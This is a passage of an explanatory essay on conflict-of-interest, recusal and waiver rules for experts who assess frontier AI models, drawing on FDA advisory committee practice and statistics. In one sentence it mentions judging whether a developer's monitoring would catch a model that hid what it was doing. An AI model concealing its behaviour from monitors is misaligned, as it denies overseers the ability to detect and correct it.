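# Recusal and Waivers When Nearly Every Qualified AI Expert Has Industry Ties

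## What are recusal and waivers, and why is AI a hard case?

Recusal means staying out of a decision because of a personal stake in it. A judge recuses herself from a lawsuit against a company whose shares she owns, and a scientist leaves the room when her committee discusses a drug whose maker pays part of her salary. A waiver is a written official decision that lets a person with such a stake take part anyway and gives the reasons. Courts and regulators have long relied on both. They now matter for artificial intelligence because governments and AI companies have begun to ask outside experts whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are safe. Many of the people who understand these models learned about them at the companies that build them.

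Suppose a regulator must decide whether a developer may release a new model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and wants a panel's advice first. Its staff find five people who could make sense of the test results. The first was an engineer at the developer until last year and still holds shares in it. The second is a professor whose laboratory depends on a grant from a rival developer. The third runs a small non-profit that tests the developer's models under contract. The fourth has never worked for an AI company and owns no shares in one, but her brother is a manager at the developer. The fifth is a statistician who has no industry ties but has never worked with a large model. A strict recusal rule would leave the regulator with only the statistician, while a lax one would allow a panel that understands the model but whose verdict outsiders would have good reason to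 doubt.

Something similar happened in November 2026, except that the company did the choosing. OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four research labs that evaluate AI models, would investigate its internal models and test its safety features as independent assessors. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the research teams and choose which of its staff they speak to. The magazine discloses that it has a stake of its own, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

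### Conflict, bias and the appearance of bias

A conflict of interest is a personal stake, usually financial, that a decision could affect and that could sway the judgment of the person deciding. Having one is not in itself wrongdoing. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on AI that works with human language, uses a broad definition from Davis and Stark: an interest is any influence, loyalty, concern or emotion that tends to make a person's judgment less reliable than it would normally be. By that definition, a person can have a conflict without ever acting on it, and the conflict can come from an old friendship or a brother who works at an AI developer as well as from money. Legal rules usually focus more narrowly on money, which is easier to check.

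GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a review by the auditing office of the US Congress, describes the federal government's rules for advisory committees, which are panels of outside experts that advise regulators, often by nonbinding vote. Members may not take part in a meeting that could affect their own financial interests, so a financial conflict normally leads to recusal. The agency may grant a waiver in some situations, for instance when its need for the member's expertise outweighs the potential conflict. If a member has no disqualifying financial interest but a reasonable person might question their impartiality, the agency can issue an appearance authorization, which lets the member take part anyway. The 17 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) opioid meetings that GAO examined involved 15 recusals, one waiver and seven appearance authorizations.

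On the imagined panel, the engineer with shares would need a waiver. The woman whose brother works at the developer would need only an appearance authorization, since she gains nothing herself if the model goes on sale. The professor and the contract tester are harder to classify, because their status depends on who receives the money, whether the payments are continuing, and whether the decision could change them.

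Bias is a distortion of judgment. The engineer is biased if she reads an ambiguous test result as reassuring because her shares stand to rise, even if she doesn't notice she is doing it. The appearance of bias is what a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would suspect, and the suspicion can be wrong. The engineer might judge the model more harshly than anyone else on the panel because she has seen the company cut corners, and the statistician, who appears impartial, may have made up his mind about AI companies years ago. Regulators can't observe bias directly, so conflict-of-interest rules apply to ties, which can be documented. The rules also treat the appearance of bias as a harm in itself, because a safety verdict the public doesn't trust is of little use to the regulator even if it is correct.

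### The ties found in AI

Shares and options give the most direct stake. A favourable verdict can raise the value of shares within hours, and options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, can go from worthless to valuable on the same news. The sums could be large. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes AI companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings. Shares in a rival create a less predictable incentive, because their owner gains if the regulator delays a competing product but may lose if the same strict test then applies to the rival's next model.

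A current employee's salary and career depend on the company, so few people would accept one as a neutral judge of its product. Former employees are the more common problem. They may still own shares, and they have friends at the company and habits of thought from their time there. Some leave with a grievance, which can bias them against it. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a critical post on the groups that test AI models, gives the example of Guidelight, whose chief executive was previously OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and ran the AI programme of a philanthropic fund. Such a career brings access and acquaintances, but it doesn't establish that anyone slanted a finding.

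Future employment gets less attention and may matter more, since the expert has yet to receive the money. In the follow-up post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a hypothetical evaluator who is offered a job at four times his salary, plus equity, by the company he is evaluating. The post is a polemic, but it makes the specific complaint that AEF-1, a standard a group of evaluation organisations wrote to define independence, checks employment in a way that misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers.

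Consulting fees are usually smaller than a salary and end sooner. They influence a consultant through the hope of being hired again. A consultant who advised on the model under review would also be judging her own work.

Research grants influence experts earlier and less directly. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compares the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argue that large companies act like a granting agency, deciding which proposals get money, and that researchers who need money adjust their questions to suit. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies intend this, and they think most academics mean well, but repeated contact alone can influence researchers. If they are right, a grant may affect which dangers a professor has learned to look for more than it affects her vote on one model, and recusing her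 from a single meeting would not change what she has learned to look for.

Free computing credits and access to models can tie an expert to a company more tightly than a cash fee. A cardiologist can learn her trade on patients in any large hospital, but an expert on frontier models learns on systems that a few companies own, and if she offends one of them she may lose the material for her next paper. Abdalla and Abdalla concede, against their own position, that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies open systems they guard as trade secrets, so academics who want to do good must expose themselves to conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman makes a related criticism about evaluators, that AEF-1 has no way to deal with companies using future access to influence present findings. AI differs from older fields of regulation largely because the same access creates both the expertise and the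 tie.

Evaluation contracts combine several of these pressures. The evaluator's income, access and next job may all come from the company whose model it tests, and that company chooses the evaluator. Reuters saw one contract that could bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. People familiar with the talks told Reuters in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full texts and said its practice was to redact confidential material. Mother Jones reported that Apollo Research's terms allow OpenAI to withhold information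 for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Some of this is ordinary protection of trade secrets, but whatever the publication clause, an evaluator who wants a second contract has a reason to word the first report gently.

The most indirect tie is through donors. An evaluator may take nothing from any AI company but depend on a foundation whose founder got rich from one. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported close links between the United Nations' AI panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The money can sway a verdict only if the donor cares about the share price, the evaluator knows it, and the evaluator fears losing the next grant. Each step is plausible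 but uncertain. Donors who fear AI may also prefer strict evaluators, regardless of their investments.

Critics often conflate this financial worry with a worry about shared outlook. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose donors have funded much work on AI risk. A shared outlook can bias judgment just as money can, but it isn't a financial interest, so a disclosure form that asks about stock holdings won't reveal it.

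### How many experts have these ties?

The claim that nearly every qualified AI expert has industry ties most often rests on a number from *The Grey Hoodie Project*. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the public web pages and CVs of tenure-track research faculty in the computer science departments at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for links to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Uber and OpenAI. Their narrower measure, direct funding, counts professors who had ever won a grant or award from one of the companies. The wider measure, any tie, also counts company funding for a doctorate or postdoctoral post and any past work for a company, including internships and consulting.

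| Faculty group | Direct funding, where known | Direct funding, share of whole group | Any tie, where known | Any tie, share of whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science (267) | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| Working on AI (135) | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics (49) | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

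The percentages in the AI row are calculated from the paper's totals. The paper's school-by-school counts of AI faculty with any tie do not add up to its total, so that entry is the least reliable in the table.

The 84% leaves out 119 of the 267 professors, because public pages did not settle whether they had any ties. The true share would be 47% if none of them had ties and 91% if all of them did. The 84% may be too high because professors with ties are easier to classify. A single award on a web page is enough to establish a tie, while ruling out ties requires a sufficiently complete CV.

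The wider measure also counts very old ties, such as a summer internship at IBM twenty years ago, which no sensible regulator would treat as a reason to bar a professor from judging an OpenAI model. The list of companies predates Anthropic and mixes likely parties to a dispute over a frontier model with firms that would never be one. The four departments are also elite, and Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that money and computing power concentrate there. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding* reports that 84% of computer science professors receive at least some industry funding. That matches the Grey Hoodie figure, but the paper does not mention that the figure covers only four schools, leaves out some professors and counts past jobs.

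Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued in *Science* in 2023 that industry had come to dominate the computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers on which modern AI depends. By their count, 21% of new PhDs specialising in AI at North American universities went to industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarises their argument.

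The share of new AI PhDs going into industry has since fallen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, reports that among new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went into industry, academia or government, industry took 77% in 2022 and 65% in 2024. (The 2024 figure falls to about 63% if the count includes the self-employed, the unemployed and others.) Stanford HAI takes this as a challenge to the idea of a brain drain from universities. The change looks more modest in raw numbers, because industry hired about as many of these graduates as before (280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024) while academia hired more (79 and then 145). *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a study of publication records over the past decade, found that the scholars most likely to move to industry were young, highly cited and from leading institutions, and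 an oversight panel would want such people.

A new PhD's first job is a poor measure of their ties to the AI industry. One who stays at a university may have an industry grant within a year, and one who joins a bank has gone into industry without any link to an AI developer.

The share of AI research counted as having industry ties depends heavily on how a tie is defined. In the *Science* article, 38% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one industry co-author. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) counted papers at top AI conferences that had received industry funding, and found 0.6% in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The two studies may not cover exactly the same conferences, but most of the gap between their 2020 figures comes from what they count. The narrowest definition, holding university and company posts at the same time, gives the smallest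 numbers. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* cites a study across research disciplines in which the share of authors with both ranged from under 3% to 4.6%.

None of these samples consists of people who evaluate frontier models for safety, the group that an oversight body would most want to know about. Bak-Coleman documents ties among the evaluation organisations case by case and allows for a few exceptions, but he gives no rate. The nearest evidence on how ties spread among a field's leading figures comes from social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examined 1,210 authors of studies in prominent journals, counting both disclosed ties and others found in a wider search. Only 14% had a tie to Meta, the most common one. But the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of total industry investment by the study's measure, and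 authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie that they ought to disclose. If AI resembles social media research in this, a panel that recruits by reputation will find that nearly every candidate has a conflict, but it will find many people without one among less prominent researchers. This is a guess by analogy, and AI safety researchers may have less room to avoid ties, since social media researchers can do a good deal of work without a company's help.

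### Qualified for what?

Whether nearly every qualified AI expert has industry ties also depends on who counts as an expert. If an expert is someone who has helped to build a frontier system, industry has almost all of them. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 to industry alone and one to academia alone. If an expert is someone who publishes AI research, many more are in academia, which produced 68.1% of AI papers in 2024 compared with industry's 11.5%, excluding papers with unknown affiliations. Industry's share of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers also fell, from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. The people who write most of the papers and the people who build the strongest models are largely different groups, and a regulator that treats them as one will misjudge how common industry ties are among experts.

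Deciding whether to release a model also raises questions that call for different training. Virologists can help judge whether the model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and any industry ties they have are more likely to be with drug companies than with AI developers. Statisticians can judge whether test results support the developer's claim, and universities have many who have never taken money from an AI company. Lawyers can judge whether a safety commitment is binding, though some will have clients in the industry. Security researchers have their own profession and employers outside AI, but those who know how to get a frontier model to produce its best attacks have mostly practised using access that a developer gave them. The European Commission recruited 60 experts, most of them academics, for the scientific panel under the EU's AI law, and looked separately for skills such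 as risk assessment, cyber offence and measuring computing power.

The pool of qualified experts is smallest for judging whether the training went as the developer describes, whether its monitoring would catch a model that hid what it was doing, and whether the tests pushed the model as hard as a determined attacker would. Few people have done that work outside a handful of companies. On these questions, the premise that nearly every qualified expert has industry ties is close to true, and both exclusion and waivers have their most serious drawbacks.

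## How does the FDA decide whether to recuse an adviser or grant a waiver?

The FDA has dealt with this problem for decades because it wants advice from the researchers who know a new drug best, and they have often run trials for its maker or a competitor. About 30 committees advise the agency on subjects from cancer drugs to tobacco. GAO reports that most members serve terms of up to four years as special government employees, a status in US law for people who work for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. The FDA can also appoint temporary members for a single meeting.

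A tie to a drug company doesn't stop someone from joining an FDA committee, but she may have to sit out a particular meeting or agenda item, so the FDA checks its members again before each meeting.

### From the disclosure form to a decision

Staff in the FDA centre that handles the product choose the topic and decide what expertise the meeting needs. Under the method the agency published in 2008, they listed the companies the meeting could affect, normally the sponsor (the company whose product is under review) and the makers of closely competing products. Each member received the list with a confidential disclosure form.

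On the form, a member must report any current financial interest linked to the topic that she, her spouse, a dependent child or a business partner holds. This includes investments, jobs, consulting work, contracts and grants, as well as jobs and contracts still under negotiation. If Bak-Coleman is right that the AEF-1 standard for AI evaluators misses pending offers, the FDA's rule is stricter on this point. The member must report paid speaking, writing and expert testimony only from the past 12 months. She must also report any relationship that could make her look partial, such as close ties to one of the companies involved.

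Staff in the FDA's Office of Ethics and Integrity read the adviser's disclosure form. If they find a financial conflict or an appearance problem, they and the centre's staff, who know how much the committee needs her, decide what to do. They can recuse her, with or without looking for a replacement, or she can recuse herself. If they think the committee needs her and she meets the legal criteria, they seek a waiver or an appearance authorization, and another office, which oversees all the committees, obtains the approvals.

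### What an official must find

This procedure is based on a criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 208, which covers every federal employee, including an adviser who works a few days a year. It bars employees from taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. An employee's interests include those of a spouse, minor children, business partners, any organisation the employee works for or helps to run, and any organisation with which the employee is negotiating a job. The statute sets no minimum amount, but the Office of Government Ethics, which writes the federal ethics rules, has exempted some holdings, including diversified mutual funds and small amounts of shares.

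A waiver protects the adviser as well as the agency. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter in a 1992 Institute of Medicine study of FDA committees, explains that a waiver acknowledges the conflict and lifts only the criminal liability. It also describes a consultant who reviewed a treatment for scleroderma, a disease that hardens the skin, while he was in early talks to help run an FDA-funded trial of a rival therapy. FDA staff decided that he had no conflict under agency policy and sought no waiver. The sponsor then accused him of bias, and the health department's inspector general investigated him for possible violations of the law.

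The law provides three kinds of permission, each with its own test.

| Permission | What the official must find | Does the FDA publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(1) | The stake is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of what the person does for the government | Yes |
| Waiver under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(3), for special government employees on advisory committees | The need for the person's services "outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest created by the financial interest involved" | Yes |
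| Appearance authorization under 5 CFR 2635.502 | The government's interest in having the person take part outweighs the worry that a reasonable person would doubt the agency's integrity | No |

Under the (b)(1) test, an official considers the size of the adviser's interest. The official can compare her shares with the rest of her wealth and ask how much it would matter to her if they doubled in value. Under the (b)(3) test, which Congress added in 1989 for advisory committees, the official weighs the committee's need for the adviser against the risk, so an adviser whose interest is too large for (b)(1) may still qualify if the committee needs her enough. For an AI panel, this difference could decide most cases. A former engineer whose shares in a developer make up most of her savings could hardly pass the (b)(1) test, but a regulator that had looked for someone else who understood the model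 and found no one could make a respectable case for her under (b)(3).

### One product or a whole class

These rules apply only if the meeting concerns a particular matter. The FDA's guidance on determining conflicts of interest (FDA, 2008) defines this as a decision focused on the interests of specific people or of a discrete and identifiable class. General lectures on statistical methods and training sessions for committee members do not qualify. The FDA also decided that a meeting about a draft template for recall press releases did not qualify, because the topic affected so many firms. All members may take part in such meetings, regardless of what they own.

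FDA's *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014) divides particular matters into two kinds. A matter involving specific parties concerns named companies, as when one firm applies to sell one drug. A matter of general applicability affects a whole class, such as every maker of a type of painkiller. The criminal ban covers both, but only if the decision would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the adviser's interest. The effect is direct if the decision is closely linked, as a cause, to the gain or loss, and predictable if the possibility is real and not merely speculative. The amount of money doesn't matter. The causal link is harder to show for matters of general applicability, and the FDA's 2008 method absolutely refused waivers only for matters involving specific parties.

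An AI panel that advises on whether one developer may release one model would be dealing with specific parties. A testing standard for all frontier models would be a general matter, but the conflict rules would probably still apply, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and they look like an identifiable class. A standard for press releases, by contrast, affects thousands of firms. A regulator therefore could not avoid the conflict problem by asking its panel about rules instead of models.

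### The duty to publish a waiver

Section 712 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Conflicts of interest*, 2018) requires the FDA to post each waiver on its website at least 15 days before the meeting, along with the type, nature and magnitude of the adviser's interest and the reasons for the waiver. If the FDA learns of the interest less than 30 days before the meeting, it must post this information as soon as practicable, and no later than the day of the meeting. The meeting's transcript must also include the disclosure.

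Under the FDA's 2014 guidance, an adviser's own financial interests are reported in bands, from $0–5,000 up to $25,001–50,000, with wider bands for her employer's interests. An adviser who refuses to let the FDA publish these interests may not take part. The waiver form also includes an option for her to join the discussion without voting.

The deadline gives outsiders time to object and forces staff to start early. In January 1992, before section 712 existed, FDA staff identified conflicts for two advisers three days before a meeting and faxed waiver requests to three offices the next day. Lawyers then asked for more detail about the advisers' interests.

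The FDA doesn't publish appearance authorizations. Its officials told GAO that federal ethics rules generally forbid it because the information comes from confidential disclosure reports. An outsider can therefore learn that an adviser owns $30,000 of a competitor's shares, but not that the agency authorized another adviser to participate despite a relationship with the sponsor.

### The 2008 method

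Until 2019, anyone could read how the FDA applied these tests. The 2008 guidance set out a flowchart, which the agency described as having ten steps:

1. Is the meeting about a particular matter? If not, everyone may take part.
2. Will it have a direct and predictable effect on any organisation's finances? If not, everyone may take part.
3. Staff list the affected companies and products and ask the member to fill in the form.
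4. Does she, or anyone whose interests the law counts as hers, have a financial interest in them?
5. Will the meeting directly and predictably affect that interest?
6. Is the interest still disqualifying after staff apply the exemptions?
7. Is it a conflict so serious that the FDA would not consider a waiver?
8. Are the disqualifying interests of the member, her spouse and her minor children worth $50,000 or less in total?
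9. Does the committee need her for "essential expertise"?
10. Does she pass the statutory test, which is (b)(3) for special government employees and (b)(1) for regular government employees?

If the answer at step 4, 5 or 6 was no, the member could take part in full without a waiver. In an additional eleventh step, staff checked that the waiver would fit under the yearly cap that Congress imposed in 2007 and repealed in 2012.

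The $50,000 limit covered only interests that the member currently held. Shares sold before the meeting did not count, though staff could still treat a past tie as an appearance problem. A consulting contract worth $100,000 over five years counted as $20,000. If a relationship was continuing but future payments were not fixed, staff counted the previous 12 months. When it announced the guidance in the Federal Register, FDA (2008) noted that the limit did not cover interests that the law attributed to a member through an employer. An adviser above the limit generally could not take part, however much the committee needed her, although the commissioner could make an exception.

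At step 7, the FDA refused to consider a waiver for an adviser who was leading a study of the product under review, or of a competing product for the same use, if the company concerned was funding her or her institution for that study. It also refused to consider one for the head of the department running the study if the funding covered her salary or staff, or if she helped design the trial or reviewed its data.

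At step 9, staff had to show that losing the adviser would be more than an inconvenience, though they did not have to prove that the committee could not function without her. In most cases, they had to document a search for an equally qualified person with fewer conflicts. They could also consider whether a product was so widely studied that every qualified person was likely to be at least as involved with it. According to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Policy Allows Members With Financial Conflicts To Vote*, the 2007 draft guidance would have denied a vote to any member with a financial conflict, but the FDA dropped that provision from the final version.

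This method gives uncomfortable results for the imagined AI panel in the previous section. The former engineer would normally be excluded if her shares were worth more than $50,000, however much she knew. The woman whose brother is a manager at the developer would pass the financial steps, because the law doesn't count a brother's interests as hers. The professor's grant from the rival developer would ordinarily not disqualify her if it paid for unrelated research, but if she was using it to lead a study of the rival's competing model, the FDA would refuse to consider a waiver. The head of the non-profit that tests the developer's models under contract would have the weakest case for serving if she was leading tests on the model under review.

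The FDA can exclude the person who ran the trial and still review the evidence because the sponsor must submit the trial data and other cardiologists or oncologists can read them. An AI regulator could copy the rule if it had the same power to demand evidence and enough independent people to interpret it. Otherwise, a strict version of step 7 would exclude the person outside the company who had spent the most time with the model.

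The FDA withdrew the guidance in 2019. Officials told GAO that they meant to update it for the changes Congress made in 2012, which included dropping the essential-expertise requirement and the cap. As of July 2025, their draft was still under internal review. The 2012 law also requires guidance on how the agency reviews disclosed interests that don't disqualify an adviser, and the FDA had not issued that either when GAO reported in March 2026. GAO recommended that the agency set a date for issuing guidance and, in the meantime, post the method it currently uses. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, generally agreed. The FDA does not appear to have issued a replacement since then.

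The statutory tests remain in force, and the FDA still publishes each waiver. But outsiders can't check whether the agency treats similar advisers alike, because they no longer know whether it applies a dollar limit or the list of cases where it always refuses a waiver.

### How often the FDA recuses and waives

GAO counted the June 2018 to May 2025 outcomes for the committees that review opioid painkillers. For other drug committees, it collected the FDA's figures up to September 2024. The percentages in the table are calculated from those counts.

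| Committee | Meetings | Invitations | Recusals | Financial waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid-related | 17 | 496 | 15 (3.0%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Cancer drugs | 26 | 673 | 57 (8.5%) | 24 (3.6%) |
| Antimicrobial drugs | 17 | 416 | 15 (3.6%) | 6 (1.4%) |
| Gastrointestinal drugs | 4 | 104 | 4 (3.8%) | 6 (5.8%) |
| Pharmacy compounding | 3 | 82 | 1 (1.2%) | 5 (6.1%) |
| All 17 non-opioid drug committees | 107 | 2,566 | 123 (4.8%) | 51 (2.0%) |

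An invitation here means one person asked to one meeting, so a member who attended five meetings is counted five times. The recusals include people who chose to withdraw. Across the agency, between zero and almost 4% of meeting participants received waivers each year from fiscal year 2015 to 2024.

At the non-opioid committees, the FDA issued 51 waivers and recorded 123 recusals, so roughly three in ten financial conflicts ended in a waiver. The cancer committee's share was about the same, but it had many more conflicts. That may be because cancer specialists do more work for drug companies or because more companies compete over the same cancers, but the counts don't show which. The FDA waived only one conflict in 16 at the opioid committees, and five of six at the pharmacy compounding committee, which advises on drugs that pharmacies mix themselves. The compounding and gastrointestinal committees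 held only three or four meetings each, so their figures may reflect little more than a few unusual agendas.

The FDA grants more appearance authorizations than waivers. The opioid-related meetings had seven authorizations, and the agency granted 87 to members of all its drug committees between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, compared with 51 waivers for the non-opioid committees over nearly the same years. Most of the permissions the agency gave to drug advisers with some recognised tie therefore never appeared on its website.

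### The January 2025 waiver

The FDA granted one waiver for the opioid-related meetings, for a January 2025 meeting about an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc in the lower back. A committee member owned shares in two competing companies, worth between $25,000 and $50,000 together. The FDA posted the waiver on December 23, 2024, 18 days before the meeting, and officials announced it again at the start.

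The agency's reasons match both statutory tests. It found that the member's expertise was necessary in the interest of public health, and that the shares were not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the member's work. It also noted that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments, excluding real estate. An adviser with $25,000 in the two companies must therefore have had more than $500,000 invested, and one with $50,000 more than $1 million. If the committee's advice had moved both share prices by 20%, the member would have gained or lost between $5,000 and $10,000, less than 1% of those investments. Few people would change their view of a drug's safety for that amount, though a small stake can still sway someone without their noticing.

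A weakness of the 5% comparison is that a given holding looks safer the richer its owner is. A younger adviser with $30,000 of the same shares and $60,000 of savings might have less money at stake than a wealthier one but more reason to care about it. The fixed $50,000 limit in the 2008 guidance had the opposite weakness, because it treated both advisers alike. An AI body would often face the hard version of this problem, since employees of young companies may hold most of their wealth in one company's shares.

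GAO does not say whether the FDA looked for an equally qualified adviser without such shares. Under the 2008 guidance, staff would usually have had to document that search. Without that record, a reader of the waiver can judge that the risk was small but cannot check whether the FDA needed this particular adviser.

### What the counts miss

The recusal figures cover only people whom the FDA contacted about a meeting. GAO did not examine how the agency appoints members, and section 712 does not require the FDA to count candidates whom its staff considered but never approached. In 1992, the Institute of Medicine described how this could happen. Staff telephoned possible members to ask about their finances and could drop anyone with too many industry ties, without a formal threshold. According to the National Academies chapter, few candidates were dropped at that stage because nobody yet knew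 which products the committee would discuss. That reasoning is weaker for temporary members, whom staff choose once they know the topic. Some experts may also refuse to serve because they don't want the FDA to publish their finances. The annual report to Congress must include the number of people who stayed away for reasons other than a financial conflict, but need not give their reasons.

The figures also depend on advisers filling out their forms honestly and completely. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what members disclose and don't check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant. If an adviser forgets or hides a holding, the FDA counts her as having no conflict. An AI body would be at least as vulnerable to missing disclosures, because many AI companies are private and few public records show who owns their shares.

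All this makes it harder to compare today's low rates with what the Institute of Medicine found in 1992. It reported that the rules had become so broad that "virtually no advisory committee member is untouched", and that the FDA had to consider waivers for one or more members at almost every meeting. The rules were broad because the law then had no general exemption for small or remote holdings and counted a university's grants as the professor's own interest. The Institute did not find that many members were taking part in decisions in which they had significant personal interests.

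The difference between 1992 and the recent figures doesn't necessarily mean that drug experts have cut their ties. Since then, the Office of Government Ethics has exempted small holdings and the FDA has spent years seeking people with fewer conflicts. GAO also counted individual invitations, whereas the Institute of Medicine described the membership as a whole. An AI regulator can conclude from a 5% recusal rate that the FDA can fill most seats without a conflict that the current rules recognise. The regulator can conclude much less about how many of the people the FDA most wanted had ties, or whether the AI field has enough alternatives for the same approach to work.

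### Industry seats and expert panels

In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed, citing low public trust and the need to avoid potential conflicts of interest. But these members had no vote, and GAO notes that the conflict rules did not apply to them because they were there openly to speak for industry. Federal law also requires such a representative on the committees that advise on new drugs, so the order could not apply to some of the most important committees. Removing representatives may still have some effect, since a well-informed company employee can influence a discussion without voting, but it does not address the finances of the members who do vote.

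In 2025 the FDA also held five "expert panel" meetings, which it describes as roundtable discussions with independent scientists, who can recommend regulatory action. Officials told GAO that the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs outside advice to federal agencies, does not apply to these panels. The (b)(3) waiver and the section 712 duty to post waivers apply only to committees under that act. Whether the criminal ban covers a panellist would depend on whether the FDA had made her a government employee. So while the FDA was removing nonvoting industry members from its advisory committees in the name of trust, it was also hearing from panels whose members' financial interests section 712 did not require it to publish.

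### The peptide panel of July 2026

The dispute over peptides shows how much it matters who chooses the advisers. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and clinics and websites sell unapproved ones as injections for healing injuries or looking younger. The FDA asked its pharmacy compounding committee whether pharmacies should be allowed to make seven of them. FDA scientists recommended against all seven. Earlier committees, made up mostly of university experts, had repeatedly voted against peptides, according to AP's *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026). The new list of participants included a doctor whose Florida clinics sell peptide injections and another who charges $500 for consultations about them.

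AP's *FDA reviews peptide injections favored by RFK Jr. and wellness influencers* (2026) counted at least seven people with financial ties to the industry on a panel of 20, after the FDA had added some academics without ties that week. HealthDay's *FDA Advisers Dismiss Safety Warnings, Back Four Peptide Treatments* (2026) cites a New York Times finding that the office of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had nominated eight new members, six of whom had sold peptide products. The FDA normally asks the public for nominations, but its rules also let the secretary appoint members directly.

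FDA staff raised concerns about these ties shortly before the meeting, according to a Washington Post report described in MedEsthetics' *FDA Raises Conflict of Interest Questions on Peptide Advisory Panel* (2026). The health department replied that every member had gone through the usual ethics review and that it had dropped candidates who could not meet the requirements. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, said a reputable panel would typically exclude members with a financial interest in the outcome, according to HealthDay's *FDA Scientists Warn Against Expanded Peptide Access As Kennedy Reshapes Advisory Panel* (2026). National Memo's *Inside Kennedy's FDA*, an opinion piece, claims that FDA staff never vetted the new members and asks where their waivers are. The vetting claim is unverified and contradicts the department's account.

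The owner of a clinic that sells a peptide seems to have a direct financial interest in whether pharmacies may make it. Under the law, she would need a waiver, posted at least 15 days before the meeting, unless an exemption covered her. One exemption covers some advisers who prescribe a medical product to their patients, but it is less clear that it would cover an owner who profits from selling it. Neither the department's statement that members passed an ethics review nor the press coverage shows whether they received waivers, gave up their interests or fell under an exemption.

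The committee backed the first peptide, BPC-157, by eight votes to six with one abstention. All six members who had sold peptides voted in favour, along with a compounding pharmacist and a pharmacy executive. If those six had been recused and the other votes had stayed the same, the committee would have voted six to two against. The six might have supported peptides even without the income, but a recusal rule does not require anyone to determine that. *FDA advisory committee backs two more peptides, rejects one for compounding list* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the committee backed six of the seven peptides over the two days.

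The votes did not bind the FDA. In October, PBS News carried an AP report, *FDA scientists opposed the Trump administration's move to ease peptides access* (2026), on a plan to ease access to the drugs. Six people familiar with the plan's development said that most of the agency's scientific staff had opposed it and had limited input in drafting it.

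## Do advisers with financial ties vote differently?

The July 2026 peptide vote alone can't show whether money influenced the members who had sold peptides. Since 2006, researchers have compared thousands of votes by FDA advisers with and without financial ties, and most have found small differences or none. The clearest exception is advisers tied only to the sponsor, and the difference is largest for those who sat on the sponsor's advisory board.

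### Removing the conflicted votes

Peter Lurie, the former FDA official who criticised the peptide panel, worked for the consumer group Public Citizen when he and his colleagues published *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), a study that others have since extended. They collected the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. An FDA official opened nearly every meeting by reading out the members' financial interests, so the researchers could match interests to votes. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but the transcripts recorded only 22 recusals.

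Many meetings didn't end in a vote on a product, so Lurie and colleagues studied the 76 that did. They chose one yes-or-no question from each, preferably whether the FDA should approve the drug, then recounted the votes without those of anyone who had declared a financial tie. The result stayed the same at all 43 meetings where someone had declared one, although the margin in the drug's favour shrank at 31 of them.

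The shrinking margins are weaker evidence than they look, because up to half of the votes were unanimously in favour. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug, removing any three members lowers the margin to nine, whether or not they have ties.

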